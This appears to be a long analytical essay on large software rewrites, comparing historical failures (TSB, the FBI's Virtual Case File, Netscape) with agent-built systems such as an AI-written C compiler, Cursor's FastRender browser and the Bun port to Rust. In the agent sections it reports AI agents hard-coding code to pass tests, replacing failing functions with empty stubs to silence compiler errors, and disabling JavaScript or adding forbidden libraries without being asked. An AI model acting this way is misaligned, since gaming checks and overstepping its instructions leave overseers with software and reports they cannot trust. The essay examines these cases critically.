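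The bank's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and the firm published its report in 2019. It concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that Sabis was not ready to run it. The bank planned to use two data centres at once, but engineers had tested performance in only one. The firm also criticised the board for not pressing executives harder on whether a revised timetable was realistic. TSB disputed parts of the report.

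TSB's experience mostly shows the difficulty of debugging under pressure. Staff had to trace many faults at once while customers were trying to use the bank, and they could not simply switch back to the old platform. This fits Belady and Lehman's argument that faults become entangled when too many changes go into service together. TSB's problems are little evidence of whether the code was readable, since load and configuration can bring down a well-written program.

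### How typical these cases are

Three of these projects are famous because they went wrong, and Sentinel received close attention partly because its predecessor had failed. Rewrites that go to plan rarely get a public inquiry, so anyone who learned about rewrites only from cases like these would overestimate how often they fail.

In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who study large projects at Oxford, compared the budgets and results of 1,471 IT projects. They found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six ran over its budget by 200% on average, and over its schedule by almost 70%.

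The Virtual Case File exceeded its original estimate of roughly $119 million by $51 million, or about 43%, which was worse than average but far from the extreme. Yet the FBI got almost nothing it could use. Sentinel's budget grew by about 30%, from $425 million to $551.4 million in 2014, though the later figure includes some new functions. That project gave the FBI a working system. Overruns are therefore a poor guide to whether people can correct what a project delivers. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data also cover many kinds of IT projects, so they do not give a failure rate for rewrites.

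We also can't tell from these histories how much each cause mattered. Nobody built the Virtual Case File a second time with stable requirements and the same managers, or with the same requirements and better tests. Investigators listed several causes because several were present, and they already knew the outcome.

### What changes when a rewrite takes days

Agents could finish too quickly for some of these causes to take effect. The right-hand column of the table is an inference, since all four projects took years.

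| Cause | Example | If the rewrite takes days |
|---|---|---|
| Product stands still during the build | Netscape's gap between versions | Mostly disappears |
| Requirements change during the build | Virtual Case File after September 2001 | Mostly disappears |
| Nobody has worked out what users need | Virtual Case File, built without a prototype | Remains, but early versions become cheap |
| Undocumented behaviour is lost | Netscape's FTP code | Remains, unless developers can copy or compare with the old program |
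| Parts meet real conditions too late | TSB's data centres, Sentinel's hardware | Shrinks for the code, remains for load and real users |
| Testing is too weak | Virtual Case File's schedule | Remains, and may get worse |
| Managers come and go | 15 key managers on the FBI's programme | Mostly disappears during the build |
| The customer can't judge the code | The FBI's lack of a suitable engineer | Remains |
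| Designers add too much | Netscape's decorative themes | May get worse |

Coding agents weaken Spolsky's argument about time more than his others. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Willison, 2026), the developer who ported Bun cites Spolsky's rule and says that coding agents change the tradeoff. If a company can rewrite its product in two weeks, competitors gain very little from the delay.

The argument about knowledge is stronger. Montulli's FTP code took three years because its programmers had to encounter 60 types of server, and typing faster would not have sped that up. An agent that translates those 5,000 lines can keep every special case without knowing what it is for, while one that writes a new FTP program from a description will include only the cases that somebody described or that it knows from other code. So the danger depends more on whether the rewrite starts from the old code than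 on how fast it goes.

Agents' speed could even help organisations work out their requirements. The National Research Council committee thought it essentially impossible to anticipate all of a system's requirements, and wanted the FBI to let real users try small versions first. Agents could build such a version in a day, and FBI staff could have used it to find out what they disliked before the FBI paid for the full system. This helps only if the organisation treats the first version as something to learn from. If it puts that version straight into service, it has carried out a flash cutover with a prototype, which is what the committee feared in 2004.

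A fast build could do harm at the testing stage. Suppose a replacement takes twelve months to write and eight months to test, so that testing takes 40% of the schedule, within the range the committee recommended. Now suppose agents write the same system in a week. Automated checks will also run faster, but if trials with real users, real records and a full load still take eight months, testing will take about 97% of the schedule. Managers who have seen a complete system after one week will find it very hard to wait another 35 weeks for testing to finish.

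Overambition may grow for a similar reason. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks described a "second-system effect". Designers keep their first system simple because they know they are inexperienced, then put all the ideas they saved into the second. Netscape 6 had themes that changed the browser's appearance, and Spolsky thought the company had put such features ahead of more important work. The Virtual Case File is a weaker example, because different people had designed the old system and the FBI's mission had changed. In both cases, though, each extra feature took programmers' time, which gave somebody a reason to refuse it. When adding a feature takes one more sentence in a request to an agent, that reason mostly disappears, but someone still has to review and maintain the result.

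Disputes like the FBI's with its independent reviewers may also become more common. The FBI's chief technology officer worried that giving the reviewers more access would slow down two-week sprints. If agents finish the same work in an hour, the same review will seem like a much larger delay.

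## Reports on systems that agents built from nothing

The rewrites at Netscape, the FBI and TSB took years, and people wrote all the code. Since 2025, companies have let agents build large systems from an empty repository. Three well-known cases are a C compiler at Anthropic, a browser engine at Cursor and an internal application at OpenAI. All three companies sell coding agents, and most of what we know about how the work went comes from their own staff. The code for the compiler and the browser engine is public, though, so outsiders have been able to compile it, read it and look for faults.

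### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an attempt to find the limits of Anthropic's models in early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at the company, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. The agents had no internet access. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

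A short script ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. Each session began with instructions to break the problem into small pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. Sessions had no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress in the codebase. No agent directed the others. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder, then deleted the file when it had finished. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task.

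Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests, because an agent with faulty tests will solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, set up real open-source programs for the agents to compile, and added new tests after watching the agents make mistakes. To suit the agents, the tests printed only a few lines at a time and had a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample, since agents would otherwise spend hours testing. Carlini therefore supervised the project while it ran, but by changing the tests rather than by inspecting the code.

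The task files worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among the agents. They stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the fault was not in that remainder. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

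Nobody had to understand the agents' compiler to locate a fault in it. If it compiled one file out of 100 incorrectly, the agents could find that file in about seven attempts by having GCC compile half of the remaining suspects each time. Each agent could start from a different random set of files and so work on a different bug. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding these took a further search.

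The finished compiler could build Linux for three families of processor, as well as several large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passed 99% of the checks in most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC in places. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that stage. The programs it compiled also ran slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

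Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations and mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality". Automatic checks on every change had earlier reduced this problem but not eliminated it. This fits the prediction about regressions drawn from Parnas and Naur. But Carlini didn't count the regressions, so we can't tell whether they became more common as the code grew or whether the remaining tasks were harder. One agent had the job of removing duplicate code and another of improving the program's structure, so a lack of cleanup doesn't fully explain the regressions.

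Anthropic gains when people see how much Claude can do, and the compiler was good publicity, but Carlini described its failures in detail and admitted to feeling uneasy about the result. Carlini, who had worked in penetration testing (breaking into companies' products to find their weaknesses) before joining Anthropic, worried about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

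### What compiler experts found

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the code less than two weeks after Carlini's post. Chris Lattner created LLVM, the toolkit behind many modern compilers, and now runs the AI software company Modular. He called the program a "competent textbook implementation", like one a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. The first large commit already contained the basic architecture, and the main parts had very good design documents.

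An outsider could therefore review the design of 100,000 generated lines quite quickly, but this case was unusually favourable. The agents had followed the designs of GCC and LLVM so closely that Lattner recognised many of the parts. In Naur's terms, he already had most of the theory of the program before opening it. Someone reviewing an insurer's premium calculator would start without that theory, because no textbook explains why that insurer treats flooded basements as it does.

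Lattner was more critical of the details. Several design choices suggested that the agents had worked towards passing tests instead of building general solutions, which Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment and* describes as hard-coding things to pass tests. Lattner concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite, and asked who would maintain all this new software.

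Regehr (2026) then tested how badly the agents' compiler generalised. Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which test compilers by generating random C programs. Someone had already run both tools on the agents' compiler and found that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs without reporting an error. Regehr set up YARPGen to generate programs until one failed, and used another tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then had to fix the bug and add a check for it. After 11 fixes, the compiler produced no wrong results on about 200,000 more YARPGen programs, or on about 200,000 programs from Csmith, which had not been used to find the bugs.

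This is good evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Lattner's review. If the agents had fitted the compiler's whole design to its original tests, 11 small fixes would not have been enough. It's also a rare independent test of whether people can debug and correct a system that agents generated whole. Regehr doesn't program in Rust and gave Codex no guidance beyond the shrunken examples and two trusted compilers to compare with. In one case, Codex went badly wrong because the example was invalid C, and Regehr noticed and threw the work away.

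Regehr corrected the compiler in the sense that matters here, since the tests showed whether each fix was right. But the testing tools generate programs that use only part of the C language, and Regehr did not report whether the repaired compiler still built Linux. Regehr also could not say whether the fixes were good beyond passing the tests: "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." ("Vibe coding" means accepting an agent's code without reading it.) The method relied on C compiler testing tools developed over decades and on two excellent compilers that already do the same job, and most owners of generated software will lack such resources.

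As far as these accounts show, nobody has adopted the compiler for real work, and Regehr thinks it isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers. Carlini planned to let Claude keep working on the compiler's limitations, and Regehr left a repaired copy online for anyone who wanted to continue.

### Cursor's browser engine

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a browser engine called FastRender. A browser engine turns the text of a web page into what people see on the screen. Cursor chose this project because it is a huge task with detailed public specifications. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, reported that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week and written over a million lines of code.

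Cursor first tried a scheme much like Carlini's, in which equal agents claimed tasks through a shared file. Agents failed to release their claims, and 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Lin had better results from a hierarchy in which planning agents divided up the work and gave each piece to a worker agent that did nothing else. Carlini's version may have worked because the compiler's test suite had already split the work into hundreds of small pieces.

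Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains which checks Cursor removed to go faster. One was an "integrator", an agent that examined all work before it joined the codebase. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Another was the rule that every commit had to be free of errors, which meant a single mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors, and the agents then reached about 1,000 commits an hour.

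FastRender is a very pure example of whole-system generation. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, reports that as many as 2,000 agents ran at once, which is more than any person could have kept up with. It also reports that nobody could steer a run after it started, and that Lin could only stop it.

Two days after Cursor's announcement, a blogger who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the engine and got 34 errors and no working program. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) went back through the latest 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had also accepted recent pull requests while its automatic checks were failing. The blogger suspected that the engine had never compiled and called the code "AI slop".

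The evidence for that suspicion is weaker than it looks. At 1,000 commits an hour, the latest 100 could cover as little as six minutes of work. If agents fix each error within minutes but keep adding new ones, the code may be broken at almost every moment without getting worse. Other people did get the engine to run within days. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) quotes Willison's notes from trying it, which describe a mostly correct Google home page with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In the interview, Lin showed it loading Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably.

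Still, the complaint points to a real problem for oversight. A reviewer needs a working version that isn't changing to tell a design fault from an error that some agent will repair within minutes. Lin suggested having an agent regularly take a snapshot and fix it before release, but Cursor had published its code without labelling a working version.

The interview also revealed several decisions that nobody had asked for. One agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the engine's support for it was unfinished. Others had added outside libraries for page layout and for running JavaScript, although Cursor had advertised a browser built from scratch. Lin blamed the instructions, which hadn't specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. Theories of essential complexity predict such unwanted decisions. The libraries were easy to find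 because a Rust project lists them in one short file, but an odd choice in the layout code would be much harder to spot.

Cursor's agents were fairly good at large corrections. Lin reports that their first simple version had an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser. In a later run, agents split badly broken code into many independent packages and had it working again in a few days, though Cursor itself judged the result. *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), by Software Improvement Group, a firm that sells code analysis, placed the engine among the 5% of systems that are hardest to maintain. The firm also repeated an estimate that the experiment would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

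Cursor never meant people to use FastRender. One of its engineers told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, that people "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Cursor could still benefit from the project. Lin's first post ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, and the second offers some users access to part of the system that coordinated the agents. Lin also told Willison that the browser was mainly a way to measure progress on that system, which helps explain why nobody at Cursor put more effort into making the code easy to build.

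### A million lines at OpenAI

Of the three projects, OpenAI's is the most relevant to ordinary business software, because people used the result every day, but it is also the hardest to check. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and allowed no one to write code by hand. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven did later. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, which ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes as an agent for data analysis.

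A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per request. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, so reading all the code would have meant more than 2,300 lines a day for each of them, or nearly 50 printed pages. The team made human review optional. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents to review them, and revised the code until those agents approved it. Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* (2026), an April interview with Lopopolo, advertises "0% human review".

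The engineers set rules for the structure of the whole program instead of reading each line. They divided it into business domains, such as the app's settings, and gave every domain the same six layers, from data definitions to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Services that every domain needs, such as logins, must come through a single interface. A change to one layer can therefore affect only the layers on one side of it, so anyone tracing a fault can rule out much of the program at once. Parnas recommended designs of this kind.

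Codex also wrote static analysis tools that enforce these rules. If an agent breaks a rule, the tools reject the code with an error message that explains how to fix it. Other rules limit file size and set conventions for names and log messages. When a person notices a recurring problem in the code, the team adds it to the documentation or turns it into a new rule, so that the person has to raise it only once.

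Codex copies patterns that it finds in the codebase, including bad ones, so bad patterns spread despite the rules. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". They couldn't keep pace, so they wrote principles, such as using a shared tool instead of writing a new one, and had agents search regularly for violations. Those agents propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute before they merge automatically. The agents are doing the regular restructuring that the law of increasing complexity allows for.

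Such rules control the code's structure but do little to catch errors in its behaviour. A tool can detect that the settings page depends on something it shouldn't, but not that a report adds up the wrong column. To catch such errors, the team at first relied on people trying out the product, but the testers' time became the bottleneck. The engineers then gave Codex access to the running application and its logs. An agent can now reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video of the repaired version. Someone who has never seen the code can review the fix by watching both videos, though this checks only the case they show.

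The team also stores its plans, design decisions and known problems in the codebase, because an agent cannot use what is in an engineer's head or in a chat thread. Later agents can therefore consult this record. The record may be inaccurate, so the team needs another agent to look for documents that no longer match the code.

Lopopolo defends merging with few checks on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for an internal tool whose users work near its makers, but it would have been a bad rule for TSB, where faults from one weekend took months to correct. Lopopolo acknowledges that the approach depends heavily on this codebase's structure and tools, and that nobody knows how coherent such a system will remain over years.

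OpenAI sells Codex, and outsiders can't read the code. Lopopolo also gives no figures for faults or regressions, so the main evidence that people can still correct the product is that the team keeps changing it. In Tessl's June 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week*, Lopopolo said that new engineers were making the team faster within two weeks. That would be surprisingly quick if they first had to build up a theory of a million lines, so they probably direct agents that read the code for them. We can't tell from his claim how well they understand what they are changing.

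The team also got faster with newer models, although the published figures are inconsistent. ZenML reports a twentyfold increase, from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70 a week with GPT-5.5. But Lopopolo originally reported 3.5 a day, or about 17 in a working week. If the later figure is also per engineer, the real increase was about fourfold, which would still leave far too many changes for people to read them all.

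### Later projects with stronger models

By late 2026, OpenAI had used the same approach for a product with paying customers. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk by Brian Yang, an OpenAI engineer, on how Codex built the system for advertisements in ChatGPT in six weeks, with no human-written code. Yang's team used several layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents and batched reviews of pull requests. Slop and unsafe actions by agents were still problems, and Yang advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually. Advertisers and users now depend on this code, so its faults can cost people outside the company money.

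OpenAI has also tightened some of its checks. 龙 reports in *Codex主管Tibo* that the head of Codex said in September 2026 that every pull request at the company had to pass an automatic AI security review, which could block it from merging. Lopopolo's team had started with as few blocking checks as possible.

*AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes a browser that Claude had been writing for seven weeks, using Opus 5.5 for the hardest work. The project is the closest successor to FastRender, but Senko Rašić, the programmer who started it, does not sell AI models. Rašić told Claude which websites had to work and left every technical decision to it. By November, Claude had written about 400,000 lines for the browser and another 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić used spare capacity on a $100-a-month subscription and estimates that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at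 the usual rates.

In the first few days, Rašić's agents failed much as Cursor's had early on. Many worked in parallel, edited the same files and spent most of their effort resolving conflicts. Cursor had responded by dividing the work better, but Rašić now requires Claude to implement, review and test each feature before it starts the next. Rašić also banned ready-made browser engines from the outset and required a record of every outside source, which avoided the confusion over FastRender's libraries.

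The agent runs a test page in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's browser, observes the result and writes code to match. In the resulting browser, all 2,745 elements of the BBC's page appear within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Rašić reads ordinary websites with the browser, though it still handles complicated web applications poorly.

Rašić has never looked at the code and could not review it without knowing Rust. Rašić debugs by telling Claude that a page doesn't work. This has been enough so far, and Rašić reports no maintenance problems in a codebase four times the size of Carlini's compiler. That is some evidence against the prediction that regressions will pile up, at least with a stronger model and a stricter routine. However, seven weeks is a short time, and Rašić hasn't counted regressions either.

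A missing button is easy to notice, but a security hole usually isn't. A browser runs strangers' code on its user's computer. Rašić likes to open random links in this one because it deletes all cookies when it closes, which protects against tracking. But Rašić can't tell by looking at the screen whether a malicious page could do something worse.

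## The Bun port, a million lines merged at once

A failure in Bun would affect far more people than one in Rašić's browser. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and other companies build products on it. In May 2026, agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days. The team then merged the translation in one step that added just over a million lines. The port is the closest modern test of Spolsky's argument against rewriting working code.

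Most of what we know about the port comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published that July by Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, ran the port and works at Anthropic. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and its model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did the porting work. Bun's code is public, so outsiders have been able to check some of Sumner's account.

Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to write code to free memory when the program no longer needs it. Freeing memory too early or twice can crash the program, and never freeing it gradually uses up the machine's memory. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it to Rust by hand, with no time for other fixes, so the team would never have tried.

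### From porting guide to merge

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says the guide is 600 lines long and quotes some of its rules. Agents could not use Rust's own features for asynchronous work, because the new code had to keep the old structure. They could rearrange code to satisfy the compiler, but had to leave a note so that people comparing the two versions wouldn't be confused.

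The agents also needed an ownership table. Rust requires programmers to state which part of a program owns a piece of data and how long the data lasts, and the Zig code left much of this unstated. Agents traced every field of every data structure through the program and proposed who owned it and how long it lasted, and two other agents tried to refute each proposal. Sumner read the guide and the table.

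The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two AI reviewers compared it with the original, and another agent applied their corrections.

Within two minutes of the start of the full run, agents working in the same copy of the codebase began setting aside and discarding one another's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to ban the commands responsible, then divided the work among four copies with 16 agents each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

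Two AI reviewers examined every change. They could not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called an outside library to close a connection. The library would close it a moment later, but Rust would already have freed the connection's memory, and the library would then free that memory again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but an AI reviewer caught the error.

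Compiling the whole program was harder. Sumner wanted to divide Bun into about 100 packages to make it compile faster, and untangling them exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Agents worked through these from midnight until 11:30 the next morning, according to Gergely. At one point, agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours.

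Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the suite could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first run on the team's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, the suite passed on all six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two families of processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the port, though he was not yet confident enough to release it.

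The model's work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that this figure seems to leave out the build servers, which had been running almost constantly since then. It also leaves out all work by agents and employees after the merge. Lockwood suggests a total approaching $800,000, but this is based on an imagined cost of $10,000 a day.

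### What Sumner read

Sumner watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions, and read "a lot of the code" himself with the two side by side.

He doesn't say how much. Reading even a tenth of the added lines in 11 days would have meant reading about 9,000 lines, or 180 printed pages, a day. So probably no person read most of the port before it was merged.

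The real human checkpoints came before the full run, when Sumner reviewed the guide and the ownership table. This made sense because a bad rule in the guide could have produced the same mistake in hundreds of files, so an hour reviewing it protected far more code than an hour reviewing any one file. But this kind of review cannot catch a mistake that an agent makes only once.

### Nineteen regressions

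By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Each had got past the compiler, the AI reviewers and the test suite. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One involved an assertion, a line that programmers add to check that something they believe about the program is true. Simplified, the two versions looked like this:

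```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)   // Rust
```

The call inside the brackets adds a file to a list and returns its position, and the assertion checks that the position is the expected one. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the call first and adds the file in every build. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is an instruction to the compiler. In a debug build, which developers use while working, it behaves like the Zig version. In a release build, which users get, the compiler removes the whole line to save time, so the program never adds the file.

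Bun uses that list to update a web page while a developer edits its code. After the port, updates failed with an error in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. A developer who tried to reproduce the failure in a debug build would have seen nothing wrong. A safe translation adds the file on one line and checks its position on the next.

Another regression had a simpler cause. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and in the original code each block held 2,048 of them. An agent wrote 64 as a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The smaller limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. A person could have found the problem by searching for leftover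 temporary values, without knowing either language very well.

The figure of 19 covers only the regressions that somebody had noticed by six weeks before the public release, when most of Bun's users were still on the Zig version, so it is not a fault rate for the port.

### Unsafe code and later checks

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check for memory errors. In July, Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 uses of the keyword. The marked code made up about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines, or roughly 4%, and 78% of the blocks were one line long. Many blocks call libraries written in C or C++, so the number will never reach zero. Sumner expects it to fall as the team moves away from a literal copy of the Zig code.

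Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, sees this as a sign that the port failed to deliver the memory safety meant to justify it. That is too harsh, because Zig had no such marking, so anyone looking for the cause of a memory bug had to suspect the whole codebase. They can now start with the marked 4%, although a mistake there may show up only as a crash elsewhere. Reviewing the marked code would still take one person about 11 working weeks at two minutes per block.

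After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock. A parser is the part of a program that reads a format such as JavaScript or CSS. Fuzzing feeds it vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. By July the parsers had run 100 billion times, and the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. Claude writes the fix for each bug the fuzzer finds, and people review it.

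Anthropic's security tool also reviewed the code 11 times. Sumner says the team dealt with its findings, but doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were. *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), an outside summary of Bun's commits, lists 36 security problems fixed in one day, two days after the merge. It doesn't show how many of them were new in the port and how many the agents had copied from the old code.

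### Andrew Kelley's objection

The best-known criticism came from Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* points out that the team trusted its test suite to catch mistakes in a million lines of "unreviewed slop", even though the same suite had missed the many memory bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. Those misses are a reason to doubt that the suite was good enough to check the new code.

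Kelley's objection is sound, because the test suite passed with all 19 regressions present. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, though, given the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading. Kelley is also hardly neutral, since relations between the two projects had soured, and Kelley already considered Bun's human-written code sloppy and was glad to see it leave Zig.

The best reply is that the port copied a design its maintainers already knew. The tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, since an old bug that survives the port leaves users no worse off. Each piece of Rust also had a Zig original, so anyone tracing a new fault could compare the two. Sumner had written the first version of Bun alone in a year, and he says that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the translation. In Naur's terms, the people who held the program's theory were still there and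 could still use it, whereas nobody is in that position with FastRender.

This is a good defence of the merge, but it gets weaker as the code changes. The team plans to rewrite the literal translation into more natural Rust, and the Zig originals will then be less useful as a guide. Agents are also making most of the changes. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in a month from robobun, the project's bot, and 790 from Sumner. Sumner wrote in August that most pull requests now came from Claude prompting Claude, whereas six months earlier they had come from people prompting Claude. The law of conservation of familiarity suggests that the maintainers will gradually lose the knowledge that made the port manageable, unless they spend time maintaining it.

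Kelley also doubts that Rust deserves the credit for Bun's improvements. For example, Bun's Linux program shrank by 18 megabytes, but by Sumner's own figures the initial port saved only 6.8 of those, and the team could have done some of the other work in Zig. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing Bun's runtime functions around the clock before the port, but Kelley says the team told Zig's developers it wasn't fuzzing anything.

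### Use, release and later bugs

Anthropic put the Rust version into Claude Code on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had no stable release yet, and the names of 563 Rust files. This confirms that Anthropic was shipping the port to its customers. But Claude Code is only one program and won't use everything Bun can do.

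Prisma, a database company, also adopted the port before its stable release. Prisma's service pauses customers' idle programs. After a pause, the Zig version of Bun treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. A Prisma engineer told Sumner that the Rust version handled this fault and a memory leak perfectly.

Other users had to wait until 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, for *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), which Sumner had announced for 7 July. The wait was much longer than the 11 days it took to write the port, but the team spent part of it on new features, so not all of that time went to checking. Meanwhile, Lockwood found 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests of all kinds.

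The release post lists more than 2,900 fixed issues, but it covers everything since version 1.3.0, including work from before the port. The release also changes some behaviour on purpose, so someone whose program breaks after the upgrade can't assume that an agent mistranslated something. A developer at the Japanese blog エンジニアノート (*【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*, 2026) moved two projects to the new version and found four things that no longer worked, all easy to fix. One was a configuration file that the old Bun had accepted and the new one rejected as malformed.

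The team has continued to change the ported code quickly. Two weeks after the release, Bun v1.4.1 fixed 202 issues and added several large features, but it also introduced at least two regressions. In one, Bun's bundler, which combines a program's files for release, could give two variables the same name, so programs that used the web framework Elysia failed to load. Worse, the same bug could make some other programs produce wrong results without any error. The other regression kept data in memory longer than necessary.

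*Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) followed within a day and fixed both regressions. The release notes explain the cause of each, and the team added a test for the naming bug. This is good evidence that the code could be debugged and corrected soon after the port, but weaker evidence that people could do it, because it's unclear from the notes whether a developer or an agent found the causes. The regressions came from changes made after the port, so they aren't evidence of how accurate the translation was.

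By the end of October, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, had moved its own code in those tasks' containers to Bun 1.4.4 (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*). Bun has so far avoided Netscape's fate, because its users did not have to wait years for the new version and at least some companies have moved to it. It is too early to say whether the code will become harder to change. The team publishes long lists of fixes but does not report how many of those faults its own recent changes caused.

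The team tested its next port more thoroughly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduces a Rust version of Microsoft's type checker, which finds certain mistakes in TypeScript code before it runs. The new checker passes all 51,210 official conformance tests, but Sumner writes that for something this complex such tests "aren't enough". The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and compared every error message from the new checker with Microsoft's. This checks the port against the original program in situations that the test writers may never have considered.

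Sumner doesn't describe a comparison on that scale for Bun itself, although the Zig version was available to run alongside the new one. Running both on a few dozen very large projects might have revealed the filename limit before the merge.

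## Benchmarks that ask agents for a whole program

Companies choose which of their agents' projects to write about, so the compiler, the browser engine and the Bun port are probably better than the average system that agents generate. Benchmarks are less selective because they give many models the same tasks and record the failures. They also let outsiders compare agents' code with human code for the same job, which is hard with a single famous project.

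### Rebuilding a program from the outside

*ProgramBench* scores an agent's program by comparing it with the original on the same inputs, much as the Bun team did with its new type checker. To ensure that agents learned about the original only by using it, Yang and colleagues set the file permissions so that agents could run the program but not open the file and reconstruct the source.

Another agent, which could see the source code, wrote the hidden tests. It ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the results, then added tests to reach code that earlier ones had missed. The final collection has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran an average of about 80% of the original's lines of code, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests. Yang and colleagues also removed every test that a dummy program could pass.

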